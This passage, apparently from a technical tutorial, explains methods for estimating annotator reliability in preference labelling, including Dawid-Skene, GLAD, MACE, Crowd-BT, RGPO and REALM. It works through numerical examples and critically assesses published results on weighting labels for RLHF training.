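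Berend and Kontorovich tested several weights on five simulated voters. In one simulation, the raw log-odds weight became the best choice at about 13 known-answer items per voter. In another, it needed about 60 to overtake the much simpler weight p̂ − ½, where p̂ is the raw reliability. The shrunken weight beat both throughout that second simulation, which drew reliabilities evenly from 0 to 1. Half the voters were therefore worse than chance, unlike the pool in any sensible project. Berend and Kontorovich also conjecture that with known reliabilities the simple weight never lowers accuracy by more than 1/16, or about six percentage points. A project with few known-answer items per annotator can therefore use the simple weight without losing much accuracy.

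### Agreement instead of an answer key

Ordinary comparisons have no answer key, but annotators' agreement on them still contains information about reliability. Two annotators who err independently agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

In the first example, the best annotator agrees with each colleague 58% of the time, and the two colleagues agree with each other 52% of the time. Let c₁₂ stand for twice the agreement rate of annotators 1 and 2, minus one. Three annotators give three such numbers for three unknown reliabilities, and the solution for the first annotator is

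$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9. The project has identified its best annotator without knowing a single right answer.

The same formula has two weaknesses. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make p₁ equal to 0.1, so agreement alone cannot distinguish good annotators from annotators who are wrong as often as good ones are right. The formula also divides by a small, uncertain number, because the two weaker annotators agree only 52% of the time. They would have to share about 2,500 comparisons for that rate to be two standard errors above chance.

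### The Dawid-Skene method

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that uses all the labels at once, even if each annotator sees only some of the comparisons. It describes every annotator by a confusion matrix, such as this one:

| Better answer | Chooses left | Chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 95% | 5% |
| Right | 40% | 60% |

Suppose an annotator chooses the left-hand answer 95% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. This annotator leans to the left. When they choose the right-hand answer, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of 0.60/0.05, or 12. When they choose the left-hand answer, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A single reliability figure would treat both choices alike. If the project codes the answers as longer and shorter instead of left and right, the annotator's confusion matrix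 will show a bias towards length. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adds a third row and column for ties, which reveals annotators who avoid committing themselves.

The program needs the right answers to fill in the matrices and the matrices to work out the right answers, so it alternates between the two. It usually takes the majority vote as a first guess. One update uses the current matrices to calculate γ, the probability that the true answer to comparison i is t:

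$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} \pi_{s} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here y_ij is annotator j's label, C is that annotator's matrix, and π_t is the share of all comparisons whose true answer is t. The other update recalculates each matrix entry from these probabilities:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,[\,y_{ij} = k\,]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

The bracket is 1 if the annotator gave label k and 0 otherwise, and both sums cover the comparisons that annotator j labelled. The entry is the share of comparisons with true answer t on which the annotator gave label k, with each comparison weighted by the probability that its true answer is t. The program also resets π_t to the average of γ. Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximization, or EM. No round makes the recorded labels less probable under the model. The program stops when the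 estimates barely change between rounds, though another solution may fit the labels better.

Two rounds can be done by hand. Ines, Jon and Kim label 20 comparisons. They all agree on nine, Ines is outvoted on one, and Jon and Kim are outvoted on five each. Assuming that each annotator errs equally often whichever response is better, a single reliability can replace the matrix. Ines matches the majority on 19 of the 20 comparisons, and Jon and Kim on 15 each, so a label from Ines multiplies the odds that the chosen response is better by 19, and a label from Jon or Kim multiplies them by 3. Where Ines is outvoted, the odds that the majority is right are 3 × 3/19, a probability of 32%. Ines's new reliability is the average probability that Ines's label is right across the 20 comparisons: (9 × 0.994 + 1 × 0.679 + 10 × 0.95)/20, or 95.6%.

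| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right when all agree | 100% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Majority is right when Ines stands alone | 100% | 32% | 22% |
| Majority is right when Jon or Kim stands alone | 100% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Reliability of Ines | 95% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Reliability of Jon and of Kim | 75% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

After one round, Ines's label already outweighs the other two combined. Further rounds raise Ines's estimated reliability to 100%, which 20 comparisons are too few to justify. Shrinkage helps here as well, and programs apply it by adding imaginary counts to each matrix.

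Huang and colleagues ran the method on MultiPref, the dataset with two experts and two crowdworkers per comparison. They scored each annotator's matrix by the average of its diagonal, which would be 0.33 for someone guessing among three labels. The mean score across annotators was 0.646. A few annotators scored below 0.4, and the researchers found that most of them had labelled very few comparisons.

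The researchers also used HelpSteer2, which does not identify its annotators. They treated each position in the list of ratings (first, second and so on) as if it were one annotator, and reported scores from 0.479 to 0.699 for six positions. But each position mixes ratings from many of the roughly 1,000 annotators, and the later positions contain harder cases because NVIDIA sought extra ratings mainly when annotators disagreed. The differences in score between positions may therefore have little to do with any annotator's reliability.

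### Adding difficulty and guessing

Dawid and Skene's matrices don't account for how hard a comparison is. Huang and colleagues claim that their scores do, but their equations contain no term for difficulty. When the evidence on a pair is evenly balanced, everyone who labelled it earns half a point, so an annotator who receives many close pairs still gets a lower score.

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each comparison its own parameter, b, for how easy it is. Its formula has the same form as Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula for expertise, but it multiplies b by the annotator's ability, a, where theirs multiplies the score gap by β. GLAD estimates a and b from the labels. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when b is 1 and 60% of the time when b is 0.2, so a mistake on an easy comparison lowers the annotator's estimated ability much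 more than a mistake on a close one.

In this formula, an annotator with positive ability never does worse than chance, however hard the pair. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, prefer standard models from educational testing. The simplest of these replaces the product ab with ability minus difficulty, so an annotator with an ability of 1 is right only 27% of the time on a pair with a difficulty of 2. This model suits comparisons in which the wrong answer is more convincing. Both approaches require estimating an extra number for every comparison, and three labels provide little information about it.

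MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or guesses. Competence is the probability of not guessing. If both labels are equally likely when an annotator guesses, a competence of 0.6 means a reliability of 0.8. Competence is nearly the same as η, the share of careful comparisons in *How Humans Help LLMs*, except that MACE assumes careful labels are always right. MACE also estimates which label each person tends to give when guessing, which helps with someone who always clicks left. But it has no separate category for honest mistakes, so it counts mistakes made from ignorance as guesses.

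Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, used MACE to filter MTurk labels. Workers guessed from a tweet how long its author would stay in a city. For each batch, the researchers repeatedly removed the worker with the lowest estimated competence and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, until it reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68.

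That figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because the procedure removes dissenters until agreement is high enough. The researchers also used MACE to combine labels from four language models, and the results matched the combined human labels on only 36% of tweets. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions would match on about 46%. At least one group must have made systematic errors, and agreement among the human annotators does not indicate which.

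### Gains over majority vote

Wullschleger and colleagues compared these methods on six datasets with known answers. The table shows F1, a measure of classification accuracy where 100 is perfect, and the standard deviation of annotators' accuracy.

| Task | Labels per item | Spread among annotators | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24 points | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
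| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 15 points | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 5.6 | 17 points | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Whether one text implies another | 10 | 12 points | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Photos (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 6 points | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Photos (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 6 points | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

The gains over majority vote tend to be larger when annotators differ more in accuracy. They reached ten points for music, where some workers knew the genres and others did not, and disappeared for photos, which nearly everybody labelled about equally well. The film review and textual implication tasks are the closest to preference labelling because they have only two options, and their gains were between half a point and three points. When the researchers replaced all the labels of some annotators on the animal task with random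 ones, the advantage over majority vote grew with the number of annotators replaced. These methods are therefore most useful when annotators vary in reliability, and a project that has already screened its annotators well should expect smaller gains.

Dawid-Skene fell slightly below majority vote on CIFAR10N. With ten classes, each annotator's confusion matrix has 90 free entries, and the average annotator had supplied only about 200 labels from which to estimate them. This problem is milder for preference labels, because a matrix for two options has only two free entries. WAWA, a simple method that weights annotators by how often they match the current consensus, scored 79.6 on music, almost as high as MACE.

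Older comparisons are also mixed. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* and *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* cite earlier benchmark studies in which Dawid-Skene did well. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) measured squared error on tasks with ordered labels. Dawid-Skene cut the error from 0.930 to 0.539 on web search results but raised it from 0.730 to 0.852 on a task about age. A version with shrinkage had errors of 0.559 on web search and 0.739 on age, close to the better of the two earlier errors on each task.

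Few projects estimate annotator reliability from overlapping labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found majority voting in 34% of the labelled datasets it reviewed, Dawid-Skene in two publications and MACE in one. Another team tried a probabilistic method but got better results from majority voting.

Preference labels have no answer key, so the evidence for them is indirect. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on MultiPref and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4. Without weights in the training loss, the win rate was 35.6% with labels from an unweighted vote and 37.5% with Dawid-Skene labels. But Dawid-Skene also marked 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12%, and training left these out, so some of the gain may come from dropping close pairs. Dropping the comparisons about which annotators felt least confident gave 36.1%.

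A project can also keep the probability γ instead of rounding it to a single label. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) found that image classifiers trained on Dawid-Skene or GLAD labels made fewer errors than those trained on majority votes, and classifiers trained on the probabilities made fewer still.

### What the methods assume

All of these methods need most annotators to do better than chance, because swapping every estimated true answer and reversing every reliability fits the labels equally well. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid this reversed solution by starting from the majority vote, and argue that it would be likely only if more than half the labels were wrong. That can happen within a single subject. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time. If people with proven expertise or high gold scores rank at the bottom, the program may have settled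 on the reversed solution.

Reliability estimates also need enough labels per annotator. An estimate from 30 overlapping comparisons is at least as uncertain as a score on 30 gold items, because the correct answers have to be estimated too. With too few labels, the most extreme scores will belong to the annotators who labeled the least, and estimates from two random halves of the data will differ widely.

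Annotators' errors must also be independent, which Berend and Kontorovich consider the truly restrictive assumption. A project can test this by checking how often pairs of annotators agree. Two people who are each 80% reliable should agree on 68% of comparisons if their errors are independent, so if they agree on 85%, they probably share some errors. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid-Skene as "a popularity contest for labels", and a group of annotators with the same bias can lead it to choose the wrong label.

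### How a shared bias wins

Five annotators label every comparison. The longer answer is better in 60% of the comparisons. Two annotators always pick the longer answer, so their true reliability is 60%. The other three judge carefully and independently, and each is right 75% of the time.

The majority vote is right in 76% of cases. But the two biased annotators always vote together, so they win whenever at least one careful colleague joins them. They match the majority 82% of the time, and the careful annotators match it only 73% of the time. From this start, Dawid-Skene gives the following estimates:

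| | True reliability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two who always pick the longer answer | 60% | 82% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| Three careful annotators | 75% | 73% | 64% | 57% | 55% |

In the first round, the biased pair outweighs all three careful annotators combined. The final labels always favour the longer answer, so they are right only 60% of the time, 16 percentage points below a plain majority vote. If the project dismisses the annotators with the lowest scores, it will lose the three careful ones.

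The pairwise test would detect a problem here. The careful annotators agree with one another on 62.5% of comparisons, but two independent annotators who are each 55% reliable should agree on only 50.5%. This difference shows that the independence assumption has failed, but not which group is right.

### Anchoring the estimate with gold items

A program can include gold items in the calculation by fixing their true answers and updating everything else as usual. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) mentions a version of GLAD that does this. A few such items are enough to rule out the reversed solution. An annotator with 90% reliability is about 43 million times as likely to get exactly nine of ten gold items right as one with 10% reliability.

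Gold labels can also supply the starting values for Dawid-Skene. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels this way to combine the outputs of two language models. Gold labels are essential when there are only two annotators, because even with two categories, the annotators' confusion matrices and the category shares contain five unknown numbers, while the annotators' labels provide only three independent proportions.

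Neither technique is enough against a shared bias. If 20 of 1,000 comparisons are gold and the biased pair fails every one, the program can still match the pair's labels on the other 980 and rate the pair 98% reliable. Starting from the correct values, 60% for the pair and 75% for the other three annotators, only delays the error. After four rounds, the estimates are 81% for the pair and 68% for the others, and in the fifth round the pair outvotes all three. The wrong solution fits the recorded labels better because high reliability is the only explanation the program allows for two people always agreeing.

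Holding the reliabilities at their gold values works better than updating them. With weights based on reliabilities of 60% for the biased pair and 75% for the careful annotators, the pair can never overrule two careful annotators who agree, and the combined labels are right 84% of the time. Telling 60% from 75% takes about 100 ordinary gold items per annotator. But if the gold set includes ten items in which the longer answer is worse, the biased pair will fail all ten and the careful annotators will get seven or eight right. Those items reveal the bias, but the project shouldn't use the score on them as a general reliability because they aren't a fair sample of the work.

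### When each comparison has one label

InstructGPT and HH-RLHF mostly had one label per comparison, so agreement between annotators could not be measured directly. One remedy is to have a second and third person label a sample of the comparisons. Another is to use a model's predictions in place of the additional human labels.

Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, combine labels with a ranking model that predicts the better item from the items' features. Each annotator has a fixed probability of flipping the true preference or, in a second version, a probability that varies with the pair. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true preferences and refitting both the model and the flipping probabilities. It was designed for several annotators per pair, but the formula for estimating the true preference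 also works with one. If the model gives A an 80% chance of being better and an annotator who flips 10% of preferences chooses B, the odds for A are 4 × 0.1/0.9, so B is better with a probability of 69%. Shared bias is again a danger, because if most annotators favour long answers, the model will learn to do the same and the algorithm will overestimate those annotators' reliability.

In October 2025, *Users as Annotators* proposed a way to estimate the reliability of people who compare answers while using a chatbot. A company cannot easily give these users gold items or duplicates, because they write their own prompts. The method instead shows them answers from two models of different strength. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users choose each about half the time. The formula for gold items then gives η, the share of comparisons that a user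 judges carefully. In this version, p is replaced by μ, the share of comparisons in which careful users prefer the stronger model's answer.

When μ is 0.9, a user who picks the stronger model in 41 of 50 comparisons has an estimated η of 0.8. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to the maximum of 1. When μ is 0.74, the margin of error doubles, and when the models are equally good, the labels contain no information about η.

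The labels alone do not determine μ either. A fully careful user with μ = 0.6 chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. The researchers mostly assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts. An error in μ matters less if the goal is only to rank users, because when all users have the same number of labels, their ranking depends only on how often each user picks the stronger model.

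The researchers simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. A reward model chose the preferred answer when a user was attentive, and a coin flip did otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on everyone's labels, then on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often each trained version beat the original model.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Users filtered by estimated attentiveness | Users filtered by true attentiveness |
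|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped only when the models differed, as the formula predicts. But the simulated users had no biases and erred only by guessing, so the experiment does not test the method's main weakness. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look attentive. And if a careful user asks about subjects on which the stronger model wins only 60% of the time, assuming a μ of 0.9 will put that user's η at 0.25. The researchers suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts when μ varies from user to user.

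## Using annotator weights in training

Weighted votes and Dawid-Skene use reliability estimates to produce better labels before training. A project can also use the estimates during training, which is often the only option when each comparison has only one label, so there are no votes to weight.

### Four losses

Let d be the score of the answer the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The Bradley-Terry probability of that label is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and ordinary training minimizes the sum of −log σ(d) over all labels.

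The simplest change is to drop annotators. If q_j is the estimated reliability of annotator j and c is a cutoff, the project trains on

$$L_{\text{drop}} = -\sum_{j:\,q_j \ge c}\ \sum_i \log \sigma(d_{ij})$$

Removing all annotators below a cutoff is appropriate for those who guess, but it also discards every label from an annotator just below the cutoff, who may still be right 70% of the time.

Another option is to correct the label. If γ_i is the probability that the recorded choice is right, for example from Dawid-Skene, the loss becomes

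$$L_{\text{correct}} = -\sum_i \big[\gamma_i \log \sigma(d_i) + (1-\gamma_i)\log \sigma(-d_i)\big]$$

Rounding γ to 0 or 1 gives a single corrected label.

A project can also keep every label as recorded and scale its loss by an annotator weight:

$$L_{\text{scale}} = -\sum_{i,j} w_j \log \sigma(d_{ij})$$

Finally, the program can learn the reliabilities together with the reward model. It assumes that annotator j reports the true preference with probability q_j and the opposite otherwise:

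$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log\big[q_j\,\sigma(d_{ij}) + (1-q_j)\,\sigma(-d_{ij})\big]$$

These losses respond differently to a label that the model gave a low probability. Under the ordinary loss, a label pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. The table shows the push from an annotator who is right 80% of the time. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary push by 2q − 1, where q is the annotator's accuracy, so this annotator gets a weight of 0.6 and one who guesses at random would get a weight of zero.

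| Loss | Model agrees with the label (d = 2) | Model contradicts the label (d = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Scaled, w = 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Corrected, γ = 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Joint, q = 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The negative number means that the label pulls the scores back together, because a label with a one-in-five chance of being wrong supports a gap of only 1.4 points. The joint loss reacts least to a contradiction because it treats the label as a probable mistake. If the model contradicts the label by four points, the push falls to 0.05 under the joint loss but rises to 0.98 under the ordinary loss.

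The joint loss gives little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the reward model's predictions. This protects the model from careless labels but can also preserve its errors. For example, if the model has already learned to score long answers higher, labels that favour short ones will have little effect on training.

Scaling has a different weakness. Suppose one unreliable annotator labels all the comparisons about tax. A weight of 0.3 makes the model learn from these labels more slowly, but there are no other labels on tax to counteract the mistakes. With enough training, the model may fit them anyway.

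### Dawid-Skene labels with a scaled loss

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues combined corrected labels with a scaled loss in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They ran Dawid-Skene on the helpfulness labels of 10,461 MultiPref comparisons from 227 annotators, and separately on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They kept the most probable answer for each comparison and left out comparisons where that answer was a tie.

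The scaling depends on how far reliable annotators agree. Each annotator who chose a side gets a share of the vote in proportion to their reliability score. If P is the total share for one answer, the agreement s and the resulting weight are

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)$$

Agreement is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when it is evenly split. The constant λ controls how much agreement affects the weight, and is set to 1 in the main experiments. The formula gives a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one a weight of 0.5, so the most disputed comparisons keep more than half the influence of the clearest.

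The annotators' reliabilities change these weights very little. When three annotators outvote a fourth and all four have equal scores, the weight is 0.59. If the three have scores of 0.7 and the dissenter has 0.5, the weight rises only to 0.64. An annotator who guesses scores about one third and still gets half the share of the average MultiPref annotator, whereas log-odds weights would give that annotator nothing.

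Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and two related losses, SimPO and IPO. SimPO leaves out the comparison with the starting model, and IPO aims for a fixed gap between the answers. Language models judged the trained models' answers against those from older versions of GPT-4. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions) and the win rate on Arena-Hard (500 difficult requests).

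| Data and loss | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO → with RGPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO → with RGPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO → with RGPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
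| HelpSteer2, DPO → with RGPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO → with RGPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO → with RGPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised all 12 AlpacaEval scores and 10 of the 12 Arena-Hard scores. The two that fell were both for Qwen on MultiPref. The largest gain, from 6.1% to 26.1%, came where SimPO had sharply lowered Llama's score, and the result was still below Llama's score before preference training. Even with RGPO, training on HelpSteer2 also left Qwen's AlpacaEval score below its starting point under all three loss functions.

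### Where the gain came from

Huang and colleagues also removed each half of the method in turn, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref:

| Version | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Scaled loss without Dawid-Skene | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Dawid-Skene labels without the scaled loss | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the Dawid-Skene labels. Scaling the loss without them barely changed the AlpacaEval score and lowered the Arena-Hard score. With the raw agreement s as the weight, the AlpacaEval score fell back to 35.5%, no better than plain DPO. The raw formula gives a three-to-one vote a weight of only 0.19, so training probably lost too much of the signal from moderately clear comparisons.

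Dawid-Skene also raised the share of ties from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2 and from 12% to 29% on MultiPref. On MultiPref, this cut the number of comparisons left for training by 19%, from 9,177 to 7,424. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO made each pass over the data about 19% faster and credit noise reduction and the weighting, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain the speedup.

The smaller dataset may also explain some of the gain in quality. When the researchers instead dropped the 4% of labels that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses, the Arena-Hard score rose to 45.2%, almost as high as with Dawid-Skene labels and no scaling. A fairer test of the reliability estimates would compare them with a plain vote that drops the same number of comparisons, those with the closest votes.

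The differences are also small compared with the probable variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues list a single random seed. As they raised λ from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5, the Arena-Hard scores were 44.4%, 46.6%, 44.3%, 46.2%, 45.3% and 45.2%. A real effect of λ would probably be smoother. These swings are nearly as large as the 2.9-point gain from RGPO, which they mark as statistically significant. The AlpacaEval score was highest with λ at 3, where the weights range only from 0.5 to 0.66, so all comparisons count almost equally.

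The gains on HelpSteer2 don't show that weighting annotators works, because reliability there is estimated for each position in the list of ratings rather than for each annotator. MultiPref does identify individual annotators, but the method's formulas include no shrinkage to stabilize the scores of those with few labels. Language models judged all the results, so a higher win rate may partly reflect a closer match to the judges' preferences.

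### Crowd-BT and joint learning

RGPO fixes the reliabilities before training starts. The alternative is to estimate them jointly with the model's scores, an approach that goes back to Crowd-BT. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) proposed this extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rank collections such as documents or images. Crowd-BT uses the joint loss given above, with one score for each item and one reliability for each annotator.

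Shared scores make it possible to check annotators' labels against each other even when the annotators have never seen the same pair. If many annotators prefer A to B and B to C, the scores predict that A will beat C. An annotator who prefers C to A then looks less reliable, even though nobody else compared those two.

When comparisons are sparse, Crowd-BT's scores can grow without limit, because raising the score of an item that won its only comparison always improves the fit to the data. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes the remedy of adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by an imaginary perfect annotator. These balanced results keep the real scores within a reasonable range.

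To use the same idea in RLHF, a project replaces the table of scores with a reward model, which can score answers that nobody has compared. *RE-PO* (2025) applies the idea to training the language model itself. It estimates how likely each label is to be correct, uses these probabilities as weights to update the language model and the annotators' reliabilities, and repeats. If an annotator has a reliability of 0.8 and the model gives their label a probability of 10%, the odds that the label is right are (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) = 4/9, a probability of about 31%.

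### One expertise value per annotator

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, tested joint learning on labels from real crowdworkers. The labels are categories for texts, such as whether a comment is a personal attack, so this is evidence about classification rather than preferences. REALM assumes that each annotator either labels as the model predicts or guesses evenly among K options:

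$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

REALM learns one expertise value β per annotator along with the model. With two options, its formula is the Crowd-BT formula with a reliability of (1 + β)/2. Since β cannot be negative, REALM can ignore an annotator who is usually wrong but cannot reverse their labels.

The models were fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, an older family of small language models. The table shows accuracy for the 250-million-parameter version, first with one label per text and then with all available labels.

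| Dataset (number of options) | One label: ordinary → REALM | All labels: ordinary | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks (2) | 84.7 → 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments (3) | 63.7 → 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews (2) | 84.2 → 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions (7) | 62.1 → 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

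REALM helped most when each text had only one label, which leaves voting and Dawid-Skene nothing to combine. But Ghiasvand and colleagues built pools with extreme differences in annotator quality. For the personal attack data, they took the 150 annotators who agreed least with the gold answers and the 150 who agreed most. A project that has screened its annotators will probably see results closer to those on the emotions dataset, which was labeled by trained raters of similar quality and where REALM made almost no difference.

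In experiments with simulated annotators, the largest gain was 50 points, on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. One simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time, so about 63% of all labels were wrong. With the largest model, ordinary training reached 26% accuracy and REALM reached 76%, close to the 78% from training on correct labels. The labels alone favoured the two bad annotators, so REALM probably identified the good one because the pretrained language model already leaned towards the right answers.

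The expertise estimates were poor on this test. An annotator who picks the right one of two options 90% of the time should have a β of 0.8, but the average estimate was 0.28, equivalent to 64% reliability. On tests with three to five options, the estimates for the best annotators were between 0.81 and 0.99. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that careful labels and guesses are hardest to tell apart when there are only two options, because a guess is right half the time. Preference labels usually have two options, so a project should not use such estimates to set pay or dismiss people, even if the estimates improve the model.

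### Low reliability or a small gap

A more basic problem with joint learning is that the same labels can have several explanations. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time. They may be perfectly reliable with a one-point gap between the answers' scores, or 80% reliable with a two-point gap. Crowd-BT predicts about 73% in both cases.

Comparisons with wider gaps can show which explanation is right. If another pair has twice the gap, the first explanation predicts 88% agreement and the second predicts 79%. On the clearest pairs, predicted agreement approaches 100% under the first explanation but never exceeds 80% under the second. A dataset with only close pairs provides little evidence for choosing between them.

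Another version of the model makes the confusion complete. Hosseini and colleagues multiply the score gap by a trust value α for each annotator:

$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(\alpha_j\,d)$$

This is the formula that Daniels-Koch and Freedman use for expertise, except that α can be negative. Doubling every score and halving every α leaves all the probabilities the same, so the labels determine only how annotators compare with one another. Hosseini and colleagues fix the scale by setting the largest trust value to 1. For Crowd-BT and similar methods, *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) normalizes the scores before evaluating them, because their scale is arbitrary.

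The scale of the reward scores matters in RLHF because training also penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. Doubling the reward scores has the same effect as halving this penalty. Researchers who add learned reliabilities should therefore retune the penalty, or they may mistake the effect of a weaker penalty for the effect of better labels.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that labels can determine both scores and trust values, apart from the overall scale, direction and starting point of the scores, if the comparisons link all the items and shared comparisons with unequal scores link all the annotators. If one annotator labels only tax questions and another only poems, the proof does not rule out that the tax annotator is excellent and the tax answers are close in quality. Using one reward model for both subjects connects them indirectly, but they point out that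 this is an effect of training, not a guarantee. A project can create the missing links by giving every annotator a few comparisons that others have also labelled.

### Two opposed groups

Suppose that on every comparison, 30 annotators usually choose one answer and 20 usually choose the other. A joint method can estimate a reliability of 0.9 for the 30 and 0.1 for the 20. It can also estimate the reverse, with the sign of every score switched. As with Dawid-Skene, both solutions fit the recorded labels equally well, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not show which is correct.

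The program reverses the labels of whichever group disagrees with its solution, then learns from them as if the two groups agreed. The final scores look like the consistent opinion of 50 people, and only the reliability estimates show the conflict.

Hosseini and colleagues examined which solution training reaches in practice. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a positive α for annotators whose labels it accepts, an α near zero for guessers, and a negative α for annotators whose labels it reverses. They simulated four annotators and ran each combination 200 times, starting with either equal scores or large random differences. The table shows how often the learned scores were in the right direction.

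| Simulated annotators | Equal starting scores | Large random starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When all starting scores are equal and all annotators are trusted equally, the first steps of training follow the majority. Training then reinforces this result by increasing the trust placed in annotators who agree with the early scores. When the starting scores are random and large, the initial direction is arbitrary, and training may keep it. When most annotators were reliable, training still reached the right direction at least 92% of the time with gaps of up to about half a point between starting scores.

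In simulations with ten annotators and equal starting scores, the resulting direction was correct about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. Accuracy was close to chance when the two groups were equal in size, and the direction was wrong when reversed annotators were in the majority. Each simulated annotator supplied the same number of labels. In a dataset like HH-RLHF, where about 20 people supplied 80% of the data, the outcome presumably depends on the majority of labels rather than of annotators, so a few prolific annotators who shared a misunderstanding could set the direction for everyone.

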